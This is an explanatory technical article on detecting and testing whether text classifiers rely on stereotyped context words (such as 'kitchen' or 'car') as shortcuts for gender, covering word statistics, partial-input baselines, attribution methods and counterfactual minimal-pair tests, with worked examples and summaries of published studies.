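# Testing whether a text classifier uses stereotyped context words as shortcuts for gender, and removing them

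## What it means for a classifier to use a stereotype as a shortcut

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. A spam filter is one example. Another, which will serve as the running example, takes an English sentence and outputs whether the person in it is a woman or a man. The pronoun determines the correct output, which is "man" for "He wiped the kitchen counter" and "woman" for "She parked the car". But if the program learned from sentences in which "kitchen" occurred mostly with women and "car" mostly with men, those words may also affect its output, making the wrong label more likely in both sentences.

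The target signal is the part of a sentence that carries the label by definition, which can be a pronoun such as "she", a gendered noun such as "father", or an explicit statement of gender. All other words in the sentence are context words. A conflict case is a sentence whose target signal points to one label while its context words point to the other, as in both examples. The task definition determines whether a context word can ever count as fair evidence, such as in a sentence with no pronoun.

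### How training produces a shortcut

Developers build such a classifier by collecting sentences with known labels and letting a training algorithm find a rule that reproduces those labels. Many now start from a language model, a program already trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. They either train it further on labelled sentences or ask it for the label in words. Either way, the classifier starts with whatever word associations the model learned from the original text.

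Logistic regression, the simplest kind of text classifier, shows why training favours any predictive word. It gives each word a weight. The weights of the words in a sentence add up to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the label "woman", so positive weights push the prediction toward "woman" and negative weights push it toward "man". Each round of training changes a word's weight in proportion to the sum of (y − p) over all sentences that contain the word, where y is 1 for a sentence about a woman and 0 for a sentence about a man.

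In an invented training set, "kitchen" occurs in 80 sentences about women and 20 about men. Before training, p is 0.5 for every sentence, so the first correction for "kitchen" is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30, in the direction of "woman". If "she" occurs in 500 sentences, all about women, its correction is 250. Both words gain weight toward "woman", and the formula does not distinguish a word that is part of the task from one that correlates with gender only because of how the data was collected. As the pronoun weights grow, the errors shrink, and the 20 "kitchen" sentences about men begin to bring the weight of "kitchen" back down. This effect is weaker when there are fewer such sentences.

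A classifier might finish training with a weight of −3 for "he", +1 for "kitchen" and zero for the other words. "He wiped the kitchen counter" then has log-odds of −2 for "woman", a probability of 12%. Without "kitchen" it would be 5%. The output is correct either way, so counting errors would not reveal the effect. If "he" is replaced with "the widower", a rarer word whose weight has only reached −0.5, the log-odds become +0.5 and the probability of "woman" rises to 62%. The output is now wrong, even though an English reader would know that a widower is a man.

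In this example, the link between "kitchen" and "woman" is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and a label that is not part of the task's definition and may not hold elsewhere. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues helped popularise the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where they argued that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks had this one cause. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but not at the beach, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in its training photographs.

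In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images of the same kind very well. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to chance because it had learned position and ignored shape. Both rules fitted the training images perfectly, so nothing in those images showed which rule the researchers intended. An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same collection, can't distinguish the two rules either, and a larger collection with the same pattern doesn't help. The researchers add that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual algorithms favour simple functions to begin with.

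### In the data, in the model, in the predictions

Discussions of stereotyped models often conflate three claims: that the data contain a correlation, that the model encodes it, and that the model uses it. Some of the confusion comes from terminology. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" to mean the correlation in the training data, whether or not a given model depends on it.

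Counting how often "kitchen" occurs in sentences with each label is enough to show a correlation in the data. The correlation means that a classifier could learn a shortcut from those sentences, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses one. A language model may also use a shortcut when the labelled sentences are perfectly balanced, because it may have learned the association in earlier training.

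To show that a model encodes the association, researchers have to examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover some property, such as gender, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model's output may not depend on it.

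The claim that a classifier uses a stereotyped word as a shortcut is causal, so supporting it requires an intervention. One can replace only "kitchen" with "garage" in a sentence and measure how much the output changes. One can also intervene inside the model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) removed a property from the activations and measured how the model's predictions changed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides the full argument into four steps. The model must contain the information; removing it must lower performance; the drop must be larger than the drop from removing an equal amount of random information; and restoring the information must bring performance close to its original level. The third step is needed because almost any damage to a model's activations makes it worse at something.

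A model can encode one gender association and output the opposite. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four models that process both images and text. They used pictures of workers whose faces and figures gave no clue to their gender. When the prompt demanded a one-word guess, the models output "male" for 88 to 97% of the hairdressers. But in the middle layers, the activations for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers were closer to words such as "woman" and "mother" than to their male counterparts. This female association faded or reversed only near the output, so inspecting the middle layers alone would have led to the wrong prediction. When the researchers removed a gender direction from the middle layers, "female" answers became rarer, which shows that the encoded association did affect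 the output, although something stronger overrode it.

### The image studies of 2017 and 2018

Much of the early evidence on gender shortcuts came from models that describe photographs, where the person's appearance is the signal the model should use and the scene is context. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on photographs labeled with an activity and who was doing it. The cook was a man in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's output for new photographs. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Averaged over all activities, the model increased the existing gender skew by five percentage points, which the researchers called bias amplification. In a second collection of photographs, they found the same effect for knives, forks and spoons, which already appeared more often with women.

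A model that classified the gender of every cook correctly would have reproduced the 33%, so the amplified figure implies errors in the direction of the stereotype. It does not show what caused those errors, because the model scored activity and person jointly. A kitchen scene could have led it to output "woman", but a woman in the picture could equally have led it to output "cooking".

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that writes captions and counted how often it used a word of the wrong gender. It did so for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. The overall error was 12.8% on test photographs with roughly three men to every woman, and 19.3% on a second set with 500 photographs of each. The second figure is almost exactly the average of 34.1% and 4.2%, so the error rose because the second set had a larger share of women, not because the model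 became worse at describing either group.

To find out what the gendered words depended on, the researchers blanked out one square of the photograph at a time and recorded how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The most influential square lay on the person in only 42.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for a square picked at random. In most photographs, then, some part of the scene affected the choice of word more than any part of the person did. This is evidence that the model used the scene, because the test changes the input and measures the effect on the output.

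A high error rate in a stereotyped setting does not prove that the stereotype caused the errors. The kitchen photographs showed 0.95 women for every man, far more than the collection as a whole, but the model's captions mentioned only 0.59. The model misgendered people in 28% of these photographs, and the lower ratio suggests that it mostly described women as men. Its general tendency to predict "man", learned from a collection in which men outnumbered women, seems to have outweighed any association between kitchens and women.

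Burns and colleagues then retrained the captioner using copies of the photographs with the person masked out. They penalised it whenever it gave "man" and "woman" different probabilities on a masked copy, and encouraged confident choices when the person was visible. The share of misgendered women fell to 13.0%. Some of that improvement came from the new model writing neutral words such as "person" more often, and the share of men it correctly called men also fell, from 75.1% to 59.0%.

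Newer models do much better on this test. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six recent models on photographs from the same collection, again counting neutral captions as correct. For every model, the error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points. But when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" after an opening such as "The doctor and", the gap reached 45 points in one model, which did worse on women, and 36 points in another, which did worse on men. So a small gap in free captions may reflect a preference for neutral words more than an ability to ignore the scene.

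### The mirror case: Bias in Bios

In the running example, gender is the label and the rest of the sentence supplies the shortcut. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied the reverse case in *Bias in Bios*, where occupation is the label and gender could be the shortcut. They collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each biography opens with a name, the words "is a" and an occupation. The researchers took the label from that first sentence, then removed the sentence so that the classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns.

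Here the words about duties, training and expertise are the target signal. The pronoun "she", which determines the label in the running example, becomes a possible shortcut. Each biography is labeled with both an occupation and a gender, so researchers can resample the collection to make the link between the two as strong or as weak as they like. This makes the collection well suited to experiments on removing shortcuts.

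One of the original classifiers, which recorded only which words occur in a biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Across occupations, the gap between women and men correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation. That alone does not show that the classifier used gender, since male and female surgeons may write about themselves differently or work in different specialties. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore deleted first names, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and left everything else unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with this classifier, and for 4.6% and 12.2% with two others. These changes show that the classifiers used the gendered words, though they affected fairly few biographies. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps without closing them, so those words were only part of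 the cause.

### Who bears the errors, and when accuracy collapses

A shortcut gives the right answer whenever a person fits the stereotype, so its errors fall on people who don't, such as men in kitchens and women who are surgeons. In a hiring tool, these errors would add to the imbalance that produced them. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of Bias in Bios, but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified as surgeons. If an employer recruited from that second group and the next classifier were trained on the result, women's share would fall further, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found when they simulated repeated rounds.

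The second danger is that the correlation can change. Matton and colleagues trained six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals on biographies in which gender matched occupation 95% of the time, then tested them on biographies with the link reversed. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random example of one occupation above a random example of the other; 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the training method, so the models mostly ranked people in the wrong order. The same models did better on this test without any such training, scoring 0.76. After training on balanced data they scored about 0.94, which shows that the biographies held ample evidence of occupation.

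*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on ten pairs of occupations. Ordinary training led to a mean accuracy of 43%, below the 50% expected by chance. Both experiments are deliberately harsh, since correlations in real populations rarely reverse this completely between training and use. Grunenwald and colleagues also corrupted a quarter of the labels, which weakens the legitimate evidence for occupation. The differences between pairs may be more informative than the average. Accuracy was 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals, who have similar biographies, and 77.3% for rappers and paralegals, whose biographies differ. Gender reduced accuracy most where the occupations were hardest to tell apart, as with "kitchen" in the widower example.

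## Finding the context words that predict the label

To test whether a classifier uses stereotyped context words, researchers first need a list of words to test. They can write one from their own knowledge of stereotypes, but it will miss less obvious words that predict gender just as well in a particular collection of texts. The methods below use the labelled data or the trained classifier to find candidate words. Researchers still have to test whether the classifier uses these words as shortcuts.

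### Counting words

The simplest method is to count how often each word occurs with each label. Words that belong to the target signal, such as "she" and "father", have to be removed first, or they will fill the top of the list. This takes some judgement, because "mother" is target signal in "The mother parked the car" but context in "He phoned his mother".

Take an invented corpus of 5,000 sentences about women and 5,000 about men, in which "kitchen" occurs in 140 of the sentences about women and 60 of those about men. Three statistics are in common use. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the word in each group:

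OR = (a/b) / (c/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of sentences about women with and without the word, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for men. For "kitchen" this gives (140/4,860) / (60/4,940) = 2.37, where a value of 1 would mean no link between the word and gender.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

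PMI = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

"Kitchen" occurs in 2% of all sentences, and half of all sentences are about women, so if the two were unrelated, 1% of sentences would contain "kitchen" and be about women. The actual figure is 1.4%, which is 1.4 times as high, so the pointwise mutual information is log₂(1.4), or about 0.49 bits.

The z-statistic measures how surprising the skew would be if the word had no link to the label:

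z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In this formula, n is the number of sentences containing the word, p̂ is the share of them that are about women, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. For "kitchen", n is 200, p̂ is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.5, so z is 0.2/0.035, or 5.7.

The statistics can rank the same words very differently. The table adds a rare word that occurs only with women and a very common word with a slight skew.

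| Word | Sentences about women | Sentences about men | Odds ratio | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 140 | 60 | 2.37 | 0.49 | 5.7 |
| trousseau | 3 | 0 | infinite | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| with | 1,120 | 880 | 1.35 | 0.16 | 5.4 |

Odds ratio and PMI both rank "trousseau" first, although it appears in only three sentences, which would all be about women one time in eight by chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by adding 100 to every count before computing PMI. Doing the same here would lower the PMI of "trousseau" to 0.02 bits and that of "kitchen" to 0.26 bits.

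Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argued for the z-statistic instead, because it accounts for both the skew and the number of occurrences. A PMI ranking tends to miss common words like "with", but they found that such words affect models' predictions. They gave trained models a single word as the entire input, using data with three possible labels. On average, words with a high z raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z did. The high-z words included common ones such as "for", "to" and "there".

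### Testing thousands of words at once

One of Gardner and colleagues' datasets has a vocabulary of 28,000 words. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 280 of them even if no word had any link to the label. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each word has to reach a significance level of 0.01/28,000. That corresponds to a z of about 5.0, which both "kitchen" and "with" exceed.

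Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms on the list. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is no greater than kα/m, and accepts every word up to that position. With α at 0.05, the threshold for the first word is 0.05/m, the same as under Bonferroni, and the threshold for the hundredth is 100 times as large.

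A further safeguard is to split the corpus, find suspect words in one half and test them again in the other. Words that made the list partly by luck will tend to show a weaker association with gender the second time. Splitting reduces statistical power, however. If "kitchen" occurs in 70 sentences about women and 30 about men in each half, its z falls to 4.0, too low for Bonferroni over 28,000 words. It would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least 17 other words had p-values as small. The second half is used to test only the words that passed in the first, and if there are 100 of them, the Bonferroni threshold drops to a z of about 3.7.

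Replication protects against chance but not against a bias that affects the whole corpus. Gardner and colleagues modelled this bias as a collector who starts from balanced material and discards a fraction r of the examples that pair a word with the "wrong" label. The favoured label's share of the word's remaining examples is then 1/(2 − r). Discarding 57% of the sentences that put a man in a kitchen would produce the 70% share in the example. Collecting more sentences in the same way only makes z larger, since z grows with the square root of n. In a very large corpus, even trivial skews become statistically significant, so it makes sense to require a minimum odds ratio as well.

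### Hiding the target signal

A partial-input baseline measures how well the context words together predict the label, which counting words one at a time can't show. The steps, set out by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, are to choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new classifier from scratch on what is left, and measure its accuracy. For the running example, this means deleting pronouns, gendered nouns and names, leaving only "wiped the kitchen counter". If the two labels are equally common, accuracy reliably above 50% means that the context predicts gender.

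The idea became well known through natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this, but Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses only, and it was right 67.0% of the time on the best-known collection. Always choosing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. On a second, more varied collection, the classifier was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the most common label.

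These patterns arose because the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. To contradict a premise, many added "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also predicted contradiction, probably because many of the original photographs showed dogs.

Examples written by a language model have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on them. Classifiers trained on one language model's output did much better on other models' output than on the human-written collection, which suggests that different models' outputs contain similar patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still trains a hypothesis-only baseline, using a modern language model in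 place of the simple classifier.

For gender, the closest equivalent comes from Bias in Bios, the collection of online biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues "scrubbed" the biographies by deleting the subject's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. A classifier that used only which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time.

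Chance was 50% because the researchers had sampled equal numbers of women and men within each of 21 occupations. Without that step, a classifier could have scored well by recognising occupations such as nurse and surgeon. According to *TaCo* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts from a model's activations, occupation alone predicts gender correctly at least 62% of the time in the full collection. Whether to balance the data this way depends on the purpose. Someone building a gender classifier would want to include occupation words among the possible shortcuts, and balancing by occupation would hide much of their effect.

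Part of the remaining accuracy came about because the deletion list was incomplete. The neural network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", some of which can directly state the subject's gender. A score above chance may therefore mean that some of the target signal remains in the text. The obvious remedy is to look at the strongest remaining words, delete those that belong to the target signal, and train again.

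In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) automated a loop of this kind. They trained a logistic regression to predict gender from scrubbed biographies, deleted the ten most predictive words for each gender, and repeated the process. The deleted words are candidate shortcuts. Those for women included "nurse", "children", "families" and "love", and those for men included "chief", "computer", "sports" and "software". Many of these reflect which occupations women and men hold, so the researchers ran the loop again on nurses alone. "Midwife", "providing" and "book" then predicted women, while "emergency", "forces", "president" and even "vanderbilt", which few people would have listed as a male stereotype, predicted men.

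The same researchers found that a probe could still recover gender from the activations of an occupation classifier trained on scrubbed biographies. Its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender was not feasible because there were too many.

### What the baseline's accuracy means

The partial-input baseline's score is a lower bound on how well the context predicts the label, so a low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A stronger classifier might extract more from the same words, and some patterns appear only when the hidden part of the input is present. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on the NLI collection. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which would seem useless to a human reader, raised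 the score to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

A high score from a classifier given only the context words doesn't show that a classifier given the full text relies on them. If the text also contains "she", the classifier may make little use of "kitchen". *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports this pattern for natural language inference. The researchers edited premises so that hypothesis-only models would fail by design, and models given the full input mostly, though not always, answered correctly. They recommend treating a high baseline score as a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input.

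### Scoring words inside a trained classifier

Counts and baselines describe the labelled data. Attribution methods score how much each word in an input influences a trained classifier's prediction, so they can also reveal associations left over from a language model's pretraining.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The simplest attribution methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when those numbers change slightly. But when a classifier is confident, slight changes may barely affect its output, so even the decisive word can have a gradient close to zero.

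Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline input that carries no information, such as one in which a blank token replaces every word. It moves from there to the real input in m small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i, bᵢ is its baseline, f is the classifier's output, such as the log-odds of "woman", and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to word i. In the logistic regression from the earlier example, each word is either present (1) or absent (0), and the gradient at every step equals the word's weight. In "He wiped the kitchen counter", "he" therefore gets a score of −3 and "kitchen" gets +1, which add up to the log-odds of −2. In a more complicated network, the scores add up to approximately the difference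 between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Methods for scoring words often disagree about the same sentence. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film review in which one method gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word and two others give it the lowest. Inspection can't show which method is right, because nobody knows which words the classifier used. The researchers therefore planted their own shortcuts so that they would know the right answer.

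They invented words, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labeled the copies according to a rule. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example with the words "zeroa" and "onea". When both occur in a film review, the one that comes first determines the label, regardless of the rest of the review. Either word alone has no effect. Adding the altered copies made the training set 20% larger.

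To confirm that the classifiers had learned the rule, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels followed only the planted shortcut. They were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. The classifiers therefore relied on the planted nonsense words, so a good attribution method should rank those words at the top. The researchers measured each method's precision, which for a two-word shortcut is the share of the two top-ranked words that were planted.

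On short film reviews with the ordered pair, the simplest method worked best for BERT, a language model from 2018. This method takes the length of each word's gradient, and its precision was 1.00. LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, scored 0.78. Integrated gradients scored 0.71, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding scored 0.31. The order almost reversed with an LSTM, an older type of network. Gradient length fell to 0.51, and gradient times embedding rose to 0.92.

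The results also depended on the baseline. When the shortcut was a single word, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with BERT's mask token. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and newer models may behave differently, so the procedure is more useful than the rankings. Anyone who wants to use attribution on a gender classifier can plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data, retrain, and see which method finds it. Real stereotypes will probably be harder to find than a planted word that determines the label, since a word like "kitchen" only makes one label more likely.

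### From single predictions to a list

Attribution scores apply to one sentence at a time, so making a list of predictive words requires averaging scores across sentences. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, averaged each word's scores across a corpus and lowered the scores of rare words. They mostly used BERT's attention weights as scores, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. Integrated gradients gave similar results.

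The top of such a list contains both legitimate words and shortcuts. To separate them, the researchers applied the same classifier to a second dataset and looked for words that were important in only one of the two. For example, "great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. They then replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed accuracy most.

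Crowd workers judged the top 50 words after each step. For film reviews, the share they considered shortcuts rose from 2% to 4% after the comparison of datasets and to 32% after the synonym test. For restaurant reviews, it rose from 18% to 30% and then to 56%. Even the final lists contained many legitimate words, so a person still has to read them. A separate trial used biographies of surgeons and physicians, with the biographies selected so that gender strongly predicted occupation. The method placed 9 of 12 known gender words in its top 50.

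Comparing datasets can miss stereotypes because it treats a word that matters in every dataset as legitimate. The link between "kitchen" and women, for example, may well hold in novels, news and reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) raise the same objection in *UNMASK* for shortcuts that arise from shared labelling methods, which are usually present in the comparison data too.

### Letting a language model propose suspects

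UNMASK first has a language model read batches of training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that recur but that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, the model writes a description and a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. In the running example, the code might return true if a sentence contains "kitchen", "stove" or "apron". Researchers can then run the code on every example and count the matches, just as they would count a single word.

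Most proposed patterns are discarded or merged. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the language model proposed 1,695 patterns. Removing near-duplicates left 506, checking and repairing the code left 418, and merging rules that matched nearly the same comments left 223. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested each rule against each label with Fisher's exact test, which uses the same four counts as the odds ratio and remains valid when they are small. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, required the link to recur in held-out data, and kept the ten rules with the best combined scores.

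Toxicity classifiers are known to treat mentions of some groups as signs of abuse. CivilComments has labels for eight such identities, so a list of suspected shortcuts can be checked against them. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and included none of the eight. UNMASK's ten rules covered six: Black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religions and LGBTQ. They missed "male" and "female", although one rule about racism and sexism was related.

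The comparison somewhat favors UNMASK, because one rule can list many words, so ten rules cover far more vocabulary than ten words. A longer PMI list might also have reached the identity words. But the result does show that target signal left in the ranking can crowd out everything else. Here that signal was insults, which are close to the definition of toxicity, as "she" is to the definition of the gender label. The researchers then tested whether a classifier uses each pattern. The inference pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, had no reliable effect on either model they tried.

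### Shortcuts that stay off the list

Some shortcuts involve combinations of words. Feng and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determined the label, while each alone occurred equally often with every label. Word statistics would give each code word a score of zero. Attribution might rank both highly but wouldn't show that they work as a pair. If a classifier adds 1 to the log-odds only when "kitchen" and "apron" occur together, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5, just as it would if each added 0.5 independently. UNMASK's rules can express combinations, but only if the language model proposes the right one.

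Topic is difficult for a different reason. The evidence is spread thinly over many words. Suppose that hundreds of domestic words each occur in 200 sentences, 52% of them about women. Each word has a z-score of 0.6, far below any sensible threshold. Yet if the words were independent, ten of them in one sentence would raise the probability of "woman" to 69%. A partial-input baseline can use this combined evidence, but its accuracy doesn't identify the words responsible.

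Stylistic cues may not involve particular words. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words had the "neutral" label, so length alone gave a classifier a clue. UNMASK can detect length because code can count words, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses topic, style and any meaning that a fixed rule can't capture. Deleting every suspect on a list along with the target signal, then retraining the partial-input baseline, can help estimate how much the list has missed. If accuracy stays well above chance, the remaining text still predicts gender through cues that aren't on the list.

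## Testing whether the model uses those words

To test whether a classifier uses a suspect word such as "kitchen", researchers change only that word and measure its reliance on the word by how much the output changes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that a word can be informative, meaning that it predicts the label in some collection of texts, even when the label is invariant to it, meaning that changing the word doesn't change the label. "He wiped the kitchen counter" is still about a man if "kitchen" is replaced with "garage", so a classifier that uses only the target signal should give the same output for both sentences.

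### Crossing the target signal with the context

The central test varies the target signal and the context word independently. The tester writes sentence frames with two gaps, such as "___ was cleaning the ___" and "___ had left the keys in the ___". The first gap takes "she", "he" or "someone", and the second takes "kitchen", "car" or a neutral word such as "hallway". Each frame produces nine sentences, which must all be grammatical and about equally plausible. Those with "she" and "kitchen" or "he" and "car" are pro-stereotypical, meaning that the target signal agrees with the stereotype. Those with "she" and "car" or "he" and "kitchen" are the anti-stereotypical, or conflict, cases.

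*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) applies this design to a Dutch version of BERT, using sentences that combine "man" or "woman" as the subject with a profession. The second gap needs care because some profession nouns, such as Dutch ones with a feminine suffix, can refer only to women. These nouns indicate gender by definition, so they belong with the target signal.

The tester records the log-odds of "woman" for every sentence. A trained classifier outputs the probability of "woman" directly. For language models, *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) added up the probabilities of all female next words, such as "She", did the same for male words, and took the logarithm of the ratio. It left out models trained to follow instructions because they gave almost no probability to either set of words at that point in the text, so the ratio would have compared two very unlikely outcomes.

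The table shows invented results for two classifiers, averaged over many frames.

| Sentence | Model A: log-odds of "woman" | Probability | Model B: log-odds of "woman" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, kitchen | 5.0 | 99.3% | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| she, car | 3.8 | 97.8% | −0.4 | 40.1% |
| he, kitchen | −3.2 | 3.9% | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| he, car | −4.6 | 1.0% | −2.8 | 5.7% |

Two sentences that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair, and the difference between their log-odds is the log-odds shift for that feature. In Model A, replacing "car" with "kitchen" raises the log-odds by 1.2 after "she" and 1.4 after "he", so the context effect averages 1.3. Replacing "he" with "she" raises the log-odds by 8.2 in the kitchen sentences and 8.4 in the car sentences, so the signal effect averages 8.3. In Model B, the context effect is 3.4 and the signal effect is 2.4.

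Model B relies heavily on the shortcut. The context words outweigh the pronoun, so the model gets both conflict cases wrong. It would still score about 90% on a test set where 90% of the sentences fit the stereotype.

Model A labels all four sentences correctly, but it also uses the context. "Kitchen" multiplies the odds of "woman" by 3.7 compared with "car". This effect is too small to change the label when the pronoun moves the log-odds by 8.3, but it might change the label when the target signal is weaker, as with "the widower" in the earlier example. Model A is a reasonable choice for someone who needs only labels for text full of pronouns, but the shortcut is worth removing for anyone who uses the model's probabilities or applies it to text where rare nouns indicate gender.

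The sentences with "someone" are underspecified inputs. They contain no target signal, so the label cannot be known from them. If the model's prediction shifts when "kitchen" is swapped for "car" in these sentences, the model associates the words with gender, but the shift could also be a reasonable guess. Evidence of a shortcut therefore has to come from the sentences with a pronoun.

Frames differ in how strongly they lean toward one gender, so the comparison should stay within each frame. The tester computes the context effect d in every frame and divides the mean by its standard error:

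t = d̄ / (s/√n)

Here n is the number of frames and s is the standard deviation of the effects. With 12 frames, a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, t is 7.5, far larger than chance would be likely to produce. Chen and colleagues compared each stereotyped concept with its own control. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences and so depends less on a few extreme values. The concept is the right unit for a claim about stereotyped words in general, because testing "kitchen" in a hundred frames provides no evidence about "apron".

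A tester who can see only the labels can still score minimal pairs. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) does this for translation into Italian, where the word for "librarian" must be feminine or masculine depending on a cue elsewhere in the sentence. Its minimal pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model follows the cue in both versions, so a model that always uses the stereotyped gender scores zero. Model B would have an ordinary accuracy of 50% on the four sentences and a minimal pair accuracy of zero. A classifier that always output "man" would get the same two scores, and the tester would need the log-odds to tell them apart.

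### Editing real sentences

Invented frames may not resemble the text a classifier will be used on, so researchers also edit real sentences. A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a real input and leaves the rest, including the correct label, unchanged. A companion test changes the target signal, and with it the correct label, to check that the output changes to match.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. Each edited review had to fit its new label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, with 41.6% overlap in the shortest reviews and 16.2% in the longest. So even careful editors disagree about the smallest sufficient edit. Swapping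 one specified word leaves less room for such disagreement than rewriting a whole review.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had the experts who knew each dataset best edit its examples. They grouped each original with its edited versions and counted a model as consistent only if it got the whole group right. They also pointed out that such tests can reveal failure but not confirm success, since no set of edits covers every nearby sentence. For example, a classifier that passes with "kitchen" and "car" may still use "apron" as a shortcut.

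Software can make the simplest edits. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a gender swap that replaces all listed words in one pass, so that "men and women" becomes "women and men". It uses the neighbouring words to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". The swap doesn't change names, so a sentence about Emma may end up with "he". It also changes words that refer to other people, so "He phoned his mother" becomes "She phoned her father". This changes the context word "mother" along with the words that show the subject's gender.

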